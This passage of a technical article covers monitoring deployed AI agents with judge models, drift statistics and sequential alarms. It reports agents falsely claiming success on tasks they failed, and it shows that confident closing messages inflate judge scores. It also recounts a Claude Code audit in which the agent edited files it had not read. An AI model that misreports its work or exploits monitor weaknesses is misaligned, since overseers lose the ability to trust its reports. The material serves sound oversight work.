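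Two passes by the same DeepSeek judge agreed more often, on 77.8% of cases, and the paper reports a κ of 0.67. That value can't be right for a yes-or-no label, since 77.8% agreement allows a κ of at most 0.58, but it may have been calculated over the full list of failure categories. Agreement between two passes of one model measures only consistency, because a model that misapplies the rubric will probably misapply it the same way twice.

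The result depends heavily on how an operator combines the two judges. State drift accounts for 44% of the failures if both judges have to agree on it, and 75% if a finding from either one is enough. Fan and colleagues report the lower figure, but even that may be too high. Two people labelled 12 failures, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. The judge found state drift in six of the 12, while one person found it in three and the other found it in one.

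κ has a weakness of its own. On a set of shopping tasks, the two DeepSeek passes agreed on 91.6% of failures, but κ was only 0.17, because both called over 90% of the failures state drift and chance agreement was therefore very high. It is best to report κ together with the raw agreement.

How closely a judge model agrees with people also depends on the question. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, scores runs against concrete criteria, and its judge agreed with people on whether the task succeeded with a κ of 0.94. *AlphaDiana* (2026) checks failed runs for 17 types of error, and κ was 0.54 between the model and people and 0.47 between two people. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model and a person labelled what an agent was doing at each step, such as planning or reasoning, and κ ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 in four of the categories. That comparison covers only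 56 steps, but together the three papers suggest that a shop should ask its judge narrow questions, such as whether the customer agreed to the amount.

Judging each step separately may also reduce accuracy. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, a judge that read the whole run agreed with people more closely than one that judged single steps. The single-step judge was too lenient.

### Finding failed runs

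A harder test for a judge is detecting failed runs in which the agent claims success. Advani gave 295 customer-service runs to five judge models with five different prompts. The highest AUC for telling false successes from true ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. Telling that judge exactly what the task required didn't help.

Advani's explanation is that a confident ending raises judges' scores. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

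The paper also claims that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When people review the 10% of runs that each method rates most suspicious, they find 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the reported figures imply that about 45% of runs were false successes in its test, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At a rate of 45%, reviewing 10% of runs can't catch more than 22% of false successes. The gap in AUC is better evidence because AUC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

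*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports an even worse result for a Mistral judge on 660 customer-service runs, of which only 64 succeeded. The judge called 99% of the runs failures. Because most runs did fail, it was right about 90% of the time, but its AUC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Measuring how far the agent's internal states were from those in successful runs worked better, with an AUC of 0.79, but a company that rents its model usually can't read those states.

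All the judges in these two experiments predate 2026, so current models may do better, as the judge in *iPrefBench* did on its own task. But a newer judge that reads only the trace still can't detect a payment that the trace doesn't record.

### Watching the sequence of actions

An operator can also look for unusual patterns in the tool calls without judging any single step. The AWS guidance for agent operators recommends monitoring behaviour patterns for anomalies. In a refund agent, these might be repeated lookups of the same order, or a refund with no policy lookup before it. Anthropic says that teams without systematic evaluation wait for complaints, reproduce each fault by hand and hope that the repair broke nothing else.

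Such pattern detectors have performed only modestly in experiments. In Naagarajan and Streif's runs, a detector of repeated action cycles had an AUC of 0.67, and one that looked for rare transitions had 0.62. Counting steps gave 0.72. Most of the failures were agents that gave up early or handed the customer to a person, neither of which requires repetition. Length is also an unreliable signal, because failed runs had longer transcripts than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter ones on retail tasks.

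Advani's classifier used the tool calls of agents managing email, payments and other personal apps to distinguish those that falsely claimed success from those that admitted failure. It reached an AUC of 0.95, but the test included no successful runs. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read data several times without changing anything. A shop can use this pattern to write a rule that if the agent says it has issued a refund, the trace must contain a call that pays one.

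### Locating the step that went wrong

Once an operator knows that a run failed, the next task is to find the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings at step 12, overlooks a film in it at step 16 and gives the wrong count at step 19. Step 16 is the decisive error because overlooking the film led to the wrong count.

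The first datasets for this task appeared in 2025. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST as covering over 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorting their failures into 14 types. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 long traces annotated by people, and the best model of the time scored 11% on them. Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that experts reached consensus on its labels over several rounds. The original methods, since surpassed, found the exact step in 25.5% of runs in one part of Who&When and 8.8% in the other.

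*DeFA* maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, lists suspicious steps and traces their effects through this map. A model then decides which correction would have rescued the run. Deng and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on Who&When, using the same model, GLM-5.2, for all of them:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
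| Read the whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Judge step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Narrow down by halves | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

*DeFA* finds the exact step almost three times as often as a single reading of the trace, but the two methods are nearly equal at getting within three steps of it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the single reading came within three steps 72.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for *DeFA*. A person who will read the surrounding steps anyway therefore gains little from *DeFA*'s more elaborate method. Exact location matters more when software uses the diagnosis automatically. When Deng and colleagues fed *DeFA*'s diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

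Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 traces in which researchers inserted an error at a known step. *DeFA* found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text-based runs, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls the single-agent part of the dataset nearly saturated. Some of this success may come from signs left by the inserted errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a word-frequency classifier that scores each step in isolation, so it can't detect that a step contradicts an earlier one. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record the agent's reasoning. In one of them, the recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no training on the labels, found only 56% to 59% of the errors in that system's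 runs.

Judges trained on such data learn the same shortcut. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored nearly 100%. Adding plausible reasoning after the error lowered the trained models' accuracy by 31 to 99 points, while the untrained judges lost at most nine.

Testing on inserted errors can also favour the wrong method. On another dataset, the word-frequency classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 50.3% of the errors overall. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 did better on errors that agents had made themselves (54.5% to 20.0%). Deployed agents produce only natural errors, so teams should choose a judge by its results on those.

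Labels for natural failures have problems too. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always picks the last step matches 67% to 96% of the labels in their customer-service runs. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step after which the agent could no longer reach the correct outcome, and found one in only 66. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, so the label marks the point where it stopped. They therefore recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule based only on position. On other datasets, several published methods still clearly outperform such a rule.

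Some failures have no single right label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure. In the run that refunded the wrong bottle, one reviewer might blame the step that fetched the latest order, and another might blame the later message that asked for confirmation without giving the order date. Correcting either step could have prevented the wrong refund.

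There is little evidence on stale records in particular. For *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to plant outdated values in 660 customer-service runs but found suitable places in only six. They also planted stale reads in programming runs, but a simple rule could detect the edit itself, so they don't count the detection scores as evidence.

### When the judge changes

A judge model's results can change while the agent stays the same, because the provider may update the model or someone may edit its prompt. *Counsel* shows that changing a single setting, reasoning effort, can have a large effect. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B raised 430 flags, 68 of them false. At low effort, it raised 453 flags on the same traces, 187 of them false. The share of false flags rose from 16% to 41%, but a chart of flags per week would barely show the change because the total rose by only 5%.

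To detect drift in the judge, an operator can have it rescore a fixed set of human-labelled traces at regular intervals and after every change. Because the traces stay the same, any lasting change in the verdicts comes from the judge. Some verdicts will vary between runs even when the judge is unchanged. The two DeepSeek passes in Fan and colleagues' study disagreed on eight of 36 failures, even with random sampling turned off. An operator should therefore score the set several times with an unchanged judge to measure normal variation.

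The fixed set also makes it possible to correct the judge's counts. Let h be the share of bad traces that the judge flags, f the share of good traces that it flags, and π the true share of bad runs. The equation that recovered the share of positive requests from the refusal rate works here too:

flag rate = h × π + f × (1 − π), so π = (flag rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose the judge flags 80% of the bad traces in the fixed set and 5% of the good ones. This week it flags 9% of 10,000 live runs, so the estimated failure rate is (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 5.3%. Then an update to the judge makes it flag 10% of good traces. If the agent hasn't changed, the judge now flags 13.7% of runs, and an operator who watches only the raw figure will think the agent has got much worse. The corrected estimate, using the new 10% rate, is (0.137 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), which is still 5.3%.

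The correction depends on accurate estimates of h and f. If the fixed set contains 100 good traces, the standard error of the 5.3% is almost three percentage points from the uncertainty in f alone. With 1,000 good traces, the total standard error is about one point. When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into good traces. If h and f are nearly equal, as they must be for a judge that calls 99% of all runs failures, no correction can help.

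If the agent starts writing differently, the judge can become less accurate, and a fixed set won't show it. Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, and 20% to 25% of the judges' and classifiers' verdicts flipped. An agent update that makes closing messages more confident could therefore raise the scores the judge gives without improving the work. Text-based monitors also depend on the customer's side of the conversation. Naagarajan and Streif compared the text of each run with that of successful runs and got an AUC of 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.55 when a different model did. A shop that tunes its monitor on simulated customers may get much worse results with real ones.

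The shop therefore also needs newly labelled traces from current traffic to re-estimate h and f. A modest number may be enough. When Advani moved the classifier between airline and retail tasks, its AUC fell to about 0.69, and 50 to 100 labelled examples per class brought it back to between 0.79 and 0.83.

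## Comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline

Human labels are expensive, and a judge model needs regular checks against them. An operator can test whether an agent still behaves as it used to without labels or a judge model, though this doesn't show whether the behaviour is correct. The test requires a record of what the agent does and a baseline, which is the period or set of runs that defines its normal behaviour.

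For the refund agent, the record of each run might include the tools it called and their order, the length of its messages, the number of retries, the cost, and whether it handed the customer to a person. AWS recommends collecting such figures, along with the number of reasoning rounds per task, for two to four weeks to establish the baseline. AWS says response times and error rates are insufficient because subtle drift first appears in measures such as tool choice and escalations, but it gives no data for this.

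### The Population Stability Index

The Population Stability Index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a model. For tool calls, let b<sub>i</sub> be the share of calls that went to tool i in the baseline and a<sub>i</sub> its share in the recent window. Then

PSI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) × ln(a<sub>i</sub> / b<sub>i</sub>)

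A tool whose share hasn't changed adds zero to the PSI, and any change adds a positive amount. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change.

Suppose the baseline is 1,000 refund runs. The agent always looks up the customer, the order and the policy, then pays a refund in 800 runs and hands the other 200 to a person. After someone edits the prompt, it skips the policy in 60% of runs:

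| Tool | Baseline calls | Recent calls | Baseline share | Recent share | Added to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.007 |
| Order lookup | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.007 |
| Policy lookup | 1,000 | 400 | 25.0% | 11.8% | 0.100 |
| Refund | 800 | 800 | 20.0% | 23.5% | 0.006 |
| Handover to a person | 200 | 200 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 0.001 |
| Total | 4,000 | 3,400 | 100% | 100% | 0.121 |

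The agent now handles most requests without looking up the policy, which counts as a moderate change under the rule of thumb. The individual values in the last column are more useful than their total, because they show that the policy lookup accounts for 82% of the PSI. The shares of the other calls rise only because all shares must add up to 100%. An operator who also records calls per run will see that nothing else changed.

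For a quantity such as cost or message length, the operator first sorts the runs into bins, often ten that each hold a tenth of the baseline runs. Chance alone produces a positive PSI, especially in small windows. With k bins, n recent runs and m baseline runs, the average PSI when nothing has changed is about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bins, a very large baseline and 50 recent runs, that average is 0.18, so a typical window from a stable agent would count as a moderate change under the rule of thumb. With 1,000 recent runs, the average is 0.009.

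AWS advises operators to keep updating the baseline, weekly for an agent still under active development and monthly or less often for a stable one, because a baseline frozen at launch will eventually make every day look abnormal. But frequent updates hide the gradual shifts that the same guidance is meant to catch. If the refund agent skips the policy in an additional 2% of runs each week, it takes 30 weeks to reach the 60% in the table. Over those weeks, a comparison with the previous week never gives a PSI above 0.001. The shop can keep two baselines, one that it updates regularly and one from the last period in which people checked the results.

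### New tools, changed order and text

PSI can't be calculated when a share is zero. Suppose an update makes the agent use a new tool to check the payment system in every run, which would have prevented the double refund caused by the stale order record. The baseline has no calls to that tool, so the formula divides by zero. Monitoring software usually replaces the zero with a small number. PSI is 1.10 if that number is 0.1% and 1.56 if it is 0.01%. Either way, PSI is at least nine times as high for this improvement as for the skipped policy.

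Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids the infinity by comparing both windows with their average, m<sub>i</sub> = (a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> ln(a<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub> ln(b<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>)

When a tool's share is zero in one window, it adds nothing to that window's sum in the JSD. JSD ranges from 0, when the two windows have identical shares, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no tool in common. It is 0.015 for the skipped policy and 0.075 for the new payment check. The second figure no longer depends on an arbitrary small number, but the payment check, which is an improvement, still scores five times as high as the skipped policy, which is a fault.

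Neither formula accounts for the sequence of steps. If the agent pays the refund before reading the policy instead of after, every share stays the same and both measures are zero. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, does detect this change. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. The distance from "customer, order, policy, refund" to "customer, order, refund, policy" is 2. However, the distance to "customer, policy, order, refund" is also 2, even though that sequence is acceptable.

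The operator therefore has to know how much healthy runs differ from each other. Suppose half the baseline runs fetch the order first and half fetch the policy first. Two random baseline runs are 1 edit apart on average. If the agent starts to pay before it reads the policy, its new runs are 2 edits away from the baseline runs on average, so the operator can detect the change. If it instead starts fetching the policy first every time, the average stays at 1 and the operator can't detect the change from it.

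To extend this comparison to free text, operators usually use embedding distance, which compares the average embedding of recent messages with the baseline average. A sudden change of topic or language moves the average a long way, but a fault in 2% of messages barely moves it. A reversed verdict may barely change even the embeddings of the affected messages, for the same reason that BERTScore tends to miss such reversals. Comparing answers to equivalent requests removes the effect of a changed mix of topics, but rare faults and reversed verdicts remain hard to detect.

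### The Agent Stability Index

In January 2026, Rath proposed combining twelve measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index (ASI), for systems in which several agents divide the work.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Embedding similarity of answers to equivalent requests; edit distance between chains of reasoning; match between predicted and actual accuracy |
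| Tool use | 0.25 | Frequency of each tool; order of calls; values passed to the tools |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; how closely each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; share of interactions that a person had to correct |

Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The ASI is a weighted sum of the average measure in each group. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. After that, the ASI covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when it is below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

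Not all of this works without correct answers. The accuracy match requires them, and the share of corrected interactions requires people who notice mistakes.

Averaging also makes the alarm insensitive to a fault in one area. If the tool-use group drops to zero while everything else is stable, the ASI is exactly 0.75. If the boundaries group drops to zero instead, meaning people have to correct every interaction, the ASI is 0.80. Neither value is below the threshold, so an operator would do better to watch the twelve measures separately. For an agent that works alone, such as the refund agent, the three coordination measures have no meaning. If the shop sets them to 1, the weighted average of the other nine has to fall to 0.67 before the alarm can go off.

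The three-window rule is hard to assess because Rath doesn't say how far apart the windows start. If they don't overlap, three windows take 150 interactions. The median workflow in the paper has 127, so most workflows would end before an alarm was possible. If each window starts one interaction after the last, three low scores in a row come from almost the same data, so the second and third add little evidence of drift.

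All the results come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which the simulation's settings determined which outputs were correct. Task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for systems with an ASI below 0.70. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Nearly half of the agents developed "semantic drift", a gradual departure from the original purpose of the task, within 600 interactions. The p-values below 0.001 add little evidence, because a simulation can produce any number of runs.

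Part of the link between a low ASI and poor results is true by definition, because human corrections lower the ASI and are also counted among the results. The reported benefit of one countermeasure has a similar weakness. "Adaptive behavioral anchoring" adds examples from the baseline period to the prompt, and after 200 interactions the simulated ASI was 0.86 with it and 0.67 without. These examples should make an agent behave more as it did in the baseline period, and the ASI measures that similarity, whether or not the baseline behaviour was right.

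The limitations section refers to financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months, which suggests that Rath observed real systems, but the methods section describes only simulated ones. The paper therefore doesn't show whether deployed agents drift at similar rates, whether the ASI falls before their results get worse, or how often a healthy agent would set off the alarm.

### Two proposals for earlier warning

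Some researchers hope to find a signal that changes before the damage is visible. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes an Intent Drift Score for single long dialogues in which each step looks right but the conversation drifts from what the user wanted. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals, and computing it takes time proportional to the dialogue's length. It is "prefix-monotone", which for a drift score means it never falls as the dialogue grows. This suits an alarm, but the score can't show that an agent has returned to its task, and long dialogues will tend to score higher than short ones.

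The paper reports that the score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and identifies drift significantly earlier than BLEU or ROUGE. The correlation is the better evidence, because BLEU and ROUGE were not designed to detect a change of purpose and so are weak baselines. Earlier detection is also an advantage only at an equal false-alarm rate, since a monitor that always signals drift would detect it first.

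In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) looks for a "leading indicator" of change in an agent's character, meaning its voice and stated values. Tanner argues that by the time people notice that an agent no longer sounds like itself, it has been changing for a while. Tanner tested Ada, an agent that receives a document describing its identity at the start of every session. Ada was asked a few fixed questions, such as a challenge to its identity, and Tanner compared the distributions of its opening words using the square root of JSD.

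At the start of a session, all 50 answers to the identity challenge opened with "I". After 155,000 tokens of filler text, the answers opened with "This", as they did for the same model without the identity document. Tanner rated Ada's answers himself, and the ratings stayed at five out of five throughout. Without a decline in ratings, the test could not show whether the indicator changes before quality does, although Tanner first took the result as a sign that it does.

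The filler was also a single repeated passage. When Tanner used varied text instead, his overall measure of the distances between Ada's answers showed no change up to 150,000 tokens, and he attributes the earlier result on that measure to the repetition. Nobody has repeated the opening-word test with varied text. The experiment therefore demonstrates an easy way to detect a change in an agent's wording, but it doesn't show that the change predicts anything an operator cares about.

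### The audit of Claude Code sessions

PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports a complaint that Stella Laurenzo made on GitHub in spring 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. TechRadar quotes her as writing that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks". Her complaint draws on data from real work, covering 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted the full report as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The report describes Vanik's own session logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text.

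The report compares two weeks of good work with what came after:

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the good period, the agent typically read the file, searched for other code that used it, and then made a precise change. Later it often edited straight away. The ratio of all research actions to all changes fell from 8.7 to 2.8. Reads dropped from 46.5% to 31.0% of tool calls, and edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. With all other calls as a third category, the PSI is 0.14, only slightly above the refund agent's 0.12, so an alarm set at 0.25 would not have gone off.

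Vanik counts 72 baseline edits without a prior read, or 6.2% of the total, which implies a baseline of only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last period. The baseline is also unstable, with reads per edit falling from 21.8 in its first week to 6.3 in the second and 5.2 in the third. The logs for most of January might have shown whether this baseline was typical, but Claude deleted them.

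Vanik's work also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March, he ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. About a quarter of the requests in March came from subagents, which other agents launch for research or code review. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, the main agent's history may not include the read. New projects may also need a different balance of reading and editing.

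Other figures in the report are weaker. A script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But Vanik says he added each phrase in response to an incident, and that the script had been unnecessary earlier. If the script didn't exist before March 8, the earlier count of zero means little unless he also searched the old logs. The report also claims that requests rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The February figure is probably incomplete, because the number of edits implies around 16,000 tool calls in the two baseline weeks alone.

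Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team confirmed part of Vanik's explanation. He said two changes would have affected how long the model thinks: a mode in which the model decides this for itself, and a lower default effort setting. He denied that another change, which hid the model's thinking from users, had also reduced it. Cherny also read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions already used high effort. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

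Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later acknowledged three faults in the product and said that the API, through which other companies use the models, was not affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that this account does not verify every claim in the audit. The three faults can't explain the first fall in the ratio, because they date from March and April, and reads per edit had already dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. Of the changes Anthropic has acknowledged, only the new thinking mode came early enough to be a possible cause.

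Agent Hypervisor argues that the behavioural regressions are real whatever their cause. The shift in behaviour is well documented, but calling it a regression requires other evidence, because an agent can reasonably read less when it works on familiar files. SyFI TraceLab, a collection of coding agents' traces, contains about 64,000 reads and 37,000 edits by Claude Code, or 1.7 reads per edit. That is lower than the 2.0 in Vanik's worst period, so unless those traces come from the same faulty months, a ratio of 2.0 is not in itself a sign of bad work. The case for a real decline rests on the shift combined with other evidence: users interrupted the agent more often, Fortune (2026) reported similar complaints from many developers, and the company eventually found faults.

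### When a change in behaviour means a fault

The same difficulty appears in the refund agent, where the truth about each change is known by construction:

| What happened | PSI of tool shares | JSD | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the payment system in every run | Over 1 | 0.075 | Fewer double refunds |
| The agent skips the policy in 60% of runs | 0.12 | 0.015 | Some forbidden refunds |
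| Twice as many requests need a person's decision, and the agent hands them over | 0.05 | 0.006 | None, the agent is right |
| The agent pays before it reads the policy | 0 | 0 | Some forbidden refunds |
| The shop shortens its refund window and the agent applies the old one | 0 | 0 | Some forbidden refunds |

No threshold separates the good rows from the bad ones, because the largest value belongs to an improvement and two of the three faults score zero. Edit distance would reveal the early payments but not the old refund window, which doesn't change the agent's tools, order, wording or cost.

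An average can shift because the mix of requests has changed, even if the agent handles each kind of request as before. An operator can rule out this explanation by comparing requests of the same kind. Suppose orders with one item need one order lookup and orders with several items need three. If orders with several items grow from 10% to 40% of requests, the average rises from 1.2 lookups per run to 1.8. Weighting this month's figures by the old mix of requests brings the average back to 1.2. Vanik could likewise have split his totals by project to show whether the agent also read less in the projects it had worked on since January.

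Deployment records help with the other explanations. AWS suggests plotting anomalies alongside configuration and model changes, so that a jump on the day of a prompt edit points to the edit as the likely cause. Somebody still has to judge some runs to find out whether the result is better or worse, and can use the comparison with the baseline to choose them. The shop will probably learn more about the missing policy lookups from twenty of the 600 runs without one than from twenty runs chosen at random. The comparison doesn't single out any runs affected by the shortened refund window, so the shop still needs a random audit.

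## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

Comparison with a baseline gives the shop a new score every day or week, and somebody has to decide how large a score justifies an investigation. A sequential detector replaces that judgement with a rule. It updates a running statistic with each new score and raises an alarm once the statistic crosses a threshold. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor deployed language models this way. The score can be almost any summary of a run, such as a calibration error, a human correction or the error rate in one cohort.

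Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets a fault continue for longer before the alarm goes off.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose the shop audits 100 refund decisions a day, and on average 10 of them are wrong. By chance, the daily count varies with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. A simple rule is to investigate any day with at least 20 errors, which is more than three standard deviations above average. If a fault raises the average to 13, this rule may not trigger an investigation for weeks.

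The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from many days:

C<sub>n</sub> = max(0, C<sub>n−1</sub> + x<sub>n</sub> − μ − k)

Here x<sub>n</sub> is today's number of errors, μ is the normal average, and k is half the increase that the operator wants to detect. To detect an increase of three errors a day, the shop sets k to 1.5, so each day adds the number of errors minus 11.5. In this run the fault starts on day 6 and the threshold is 10.5:

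| Day | Errors | Added | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 12 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 15 | +3.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 11 | −0.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 14 | +2.5 | 8.5 |
| 11 | 13 | +1.5 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 16 | +4.5 | 14.5, alarm |

The alarm goes off on the seventh day of the fault, although no single day came near 20 errors. Subtracting k pulls the sum back toward zero while the agent is healthy. The floor at zero keeps good weeks from pushing the sum so low that a later fault would take longer to trigger the alarm. The sum also gives an estimate of when the fault began, which is the day after it was last zero. Here it was last zero on day 5, so the estimate is day 6, and the shop can look up what it deployed that day.

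Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives thresholds for a chosen interval between false alarms, and an approximation for the time a real shift takes to set off the alarm. Applied to the refund audit, they give these averages:

| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to alarm at 13 errors a day | Days to alarm at 11.5 errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 50 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
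| 10.5 | 200 | 7.4 | 21.8 |
| 15.2 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 38.9 |

Making false alarms twenty times rarer only about doubles the time it takes to detect the larger fault. According to Bourazas, no other rule with the same interval between false alarms detects a shift of the chosen size sooner on average. The figures assume normally distributed scores, but error counts are slightly skewed toward high values, so real false alarms would be somewhat more frequent.

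The same calculation can run inside a single task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is during the run, and calls a judge model only as an escalation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) works token by token to find where invented facts begin in an answer. It cites a finding that the first token of an invented passage is fairly easy to detect (AUC near 0.8), but later tokens are not (AUC near 0.5). CUSUM would gain little from those later tokens because it is useful only when a fault keeps producing evidence.

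### Weighted averages and adjustable windows

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent scores the most weight:

z<sub>n</sub> = λx<sub>n</sub> + (1 − λ)z<sub>n−1</sub>

With λ = 0.2, today's score counts for 20%, yesterday's for 16%, the day before's for 12.8%, and so on. The alarm limit is the normal average plus L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of a single score and L sets the false-alarm rate. With L = 2.938, the limit for the refund audit is 12.9 errors. With the table's data, the EWMA rises from 10.0 on day 5 to 13.0 on day 12, so it alarms on the same day as CUSUM.

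*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the average number of scores before an alarm for detectors that watch for changes in either direction:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Limit on single scores | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA detect small shifts almost equally fast, and both are far better at this than a limit on single scores. The limit detects a sudden large fault slightly faster, so operators often run it alongside CUSUM or EWMA.

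Both methods require the operator to choose in advance how quickly to forget old scores. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, which adjusts this automatically. ADWIN keeps a window of recent scores and repeatedly compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the scores are stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed changes. One drawback is that once ADWIN has dropped the healthy scores, the faulty level becomes the new baseline, so an alarm that everybody ignores won't repeat.

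### When false alarms come too often

The false-alarm intervals for CUSUM hold only if the shop knows its normal error rate. If it estimates the rate from nine days of audits, the standard error of the average is 3/√9, or one error a day. If the true average were 11 rather than 10, false alarms would come about every 39 days instead of every 200.

Scores that depend on each other cause the same problem. In an example by Bourazas, half of each score's deviation from the average carries over to the next score, and the interval between false alarms falls from 200 scores to 38. Dependence is hard to avoid with agents because, as Xie points out, users adapt to earlier replies and each reply becomes part of the next prompt. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the ones before it and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

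### Why repeated significance tests mislead

Some teams use an ordinary significance test instead. They compare recent results with the baseline and act if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large when nothing has changed, is 0.05 or less. For a single test with a sample size chosen in advance, this gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. But a team that tests a fresh sample every week has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>) of at least one false alarm in a year.

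If each test adds new data to the old, the total chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but it still approaches 100%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studies this in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a website. If the versions are identical and someone checks after every visitor, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 by chance. The probability that this has happened by 10,000 observations is more than twice the nominal 5%.

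*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys with no real effects and tested each one 241 times, after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for repeated looks at the data kept the false positive rate below 5%.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

An always-valid p-value keeps its meaning no matter when the operator looks or why they stop. If nothing has changed, then for any stopping time T and any level s,

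Pr[ p<sub>T</sub> ≤ s ] ≤ s

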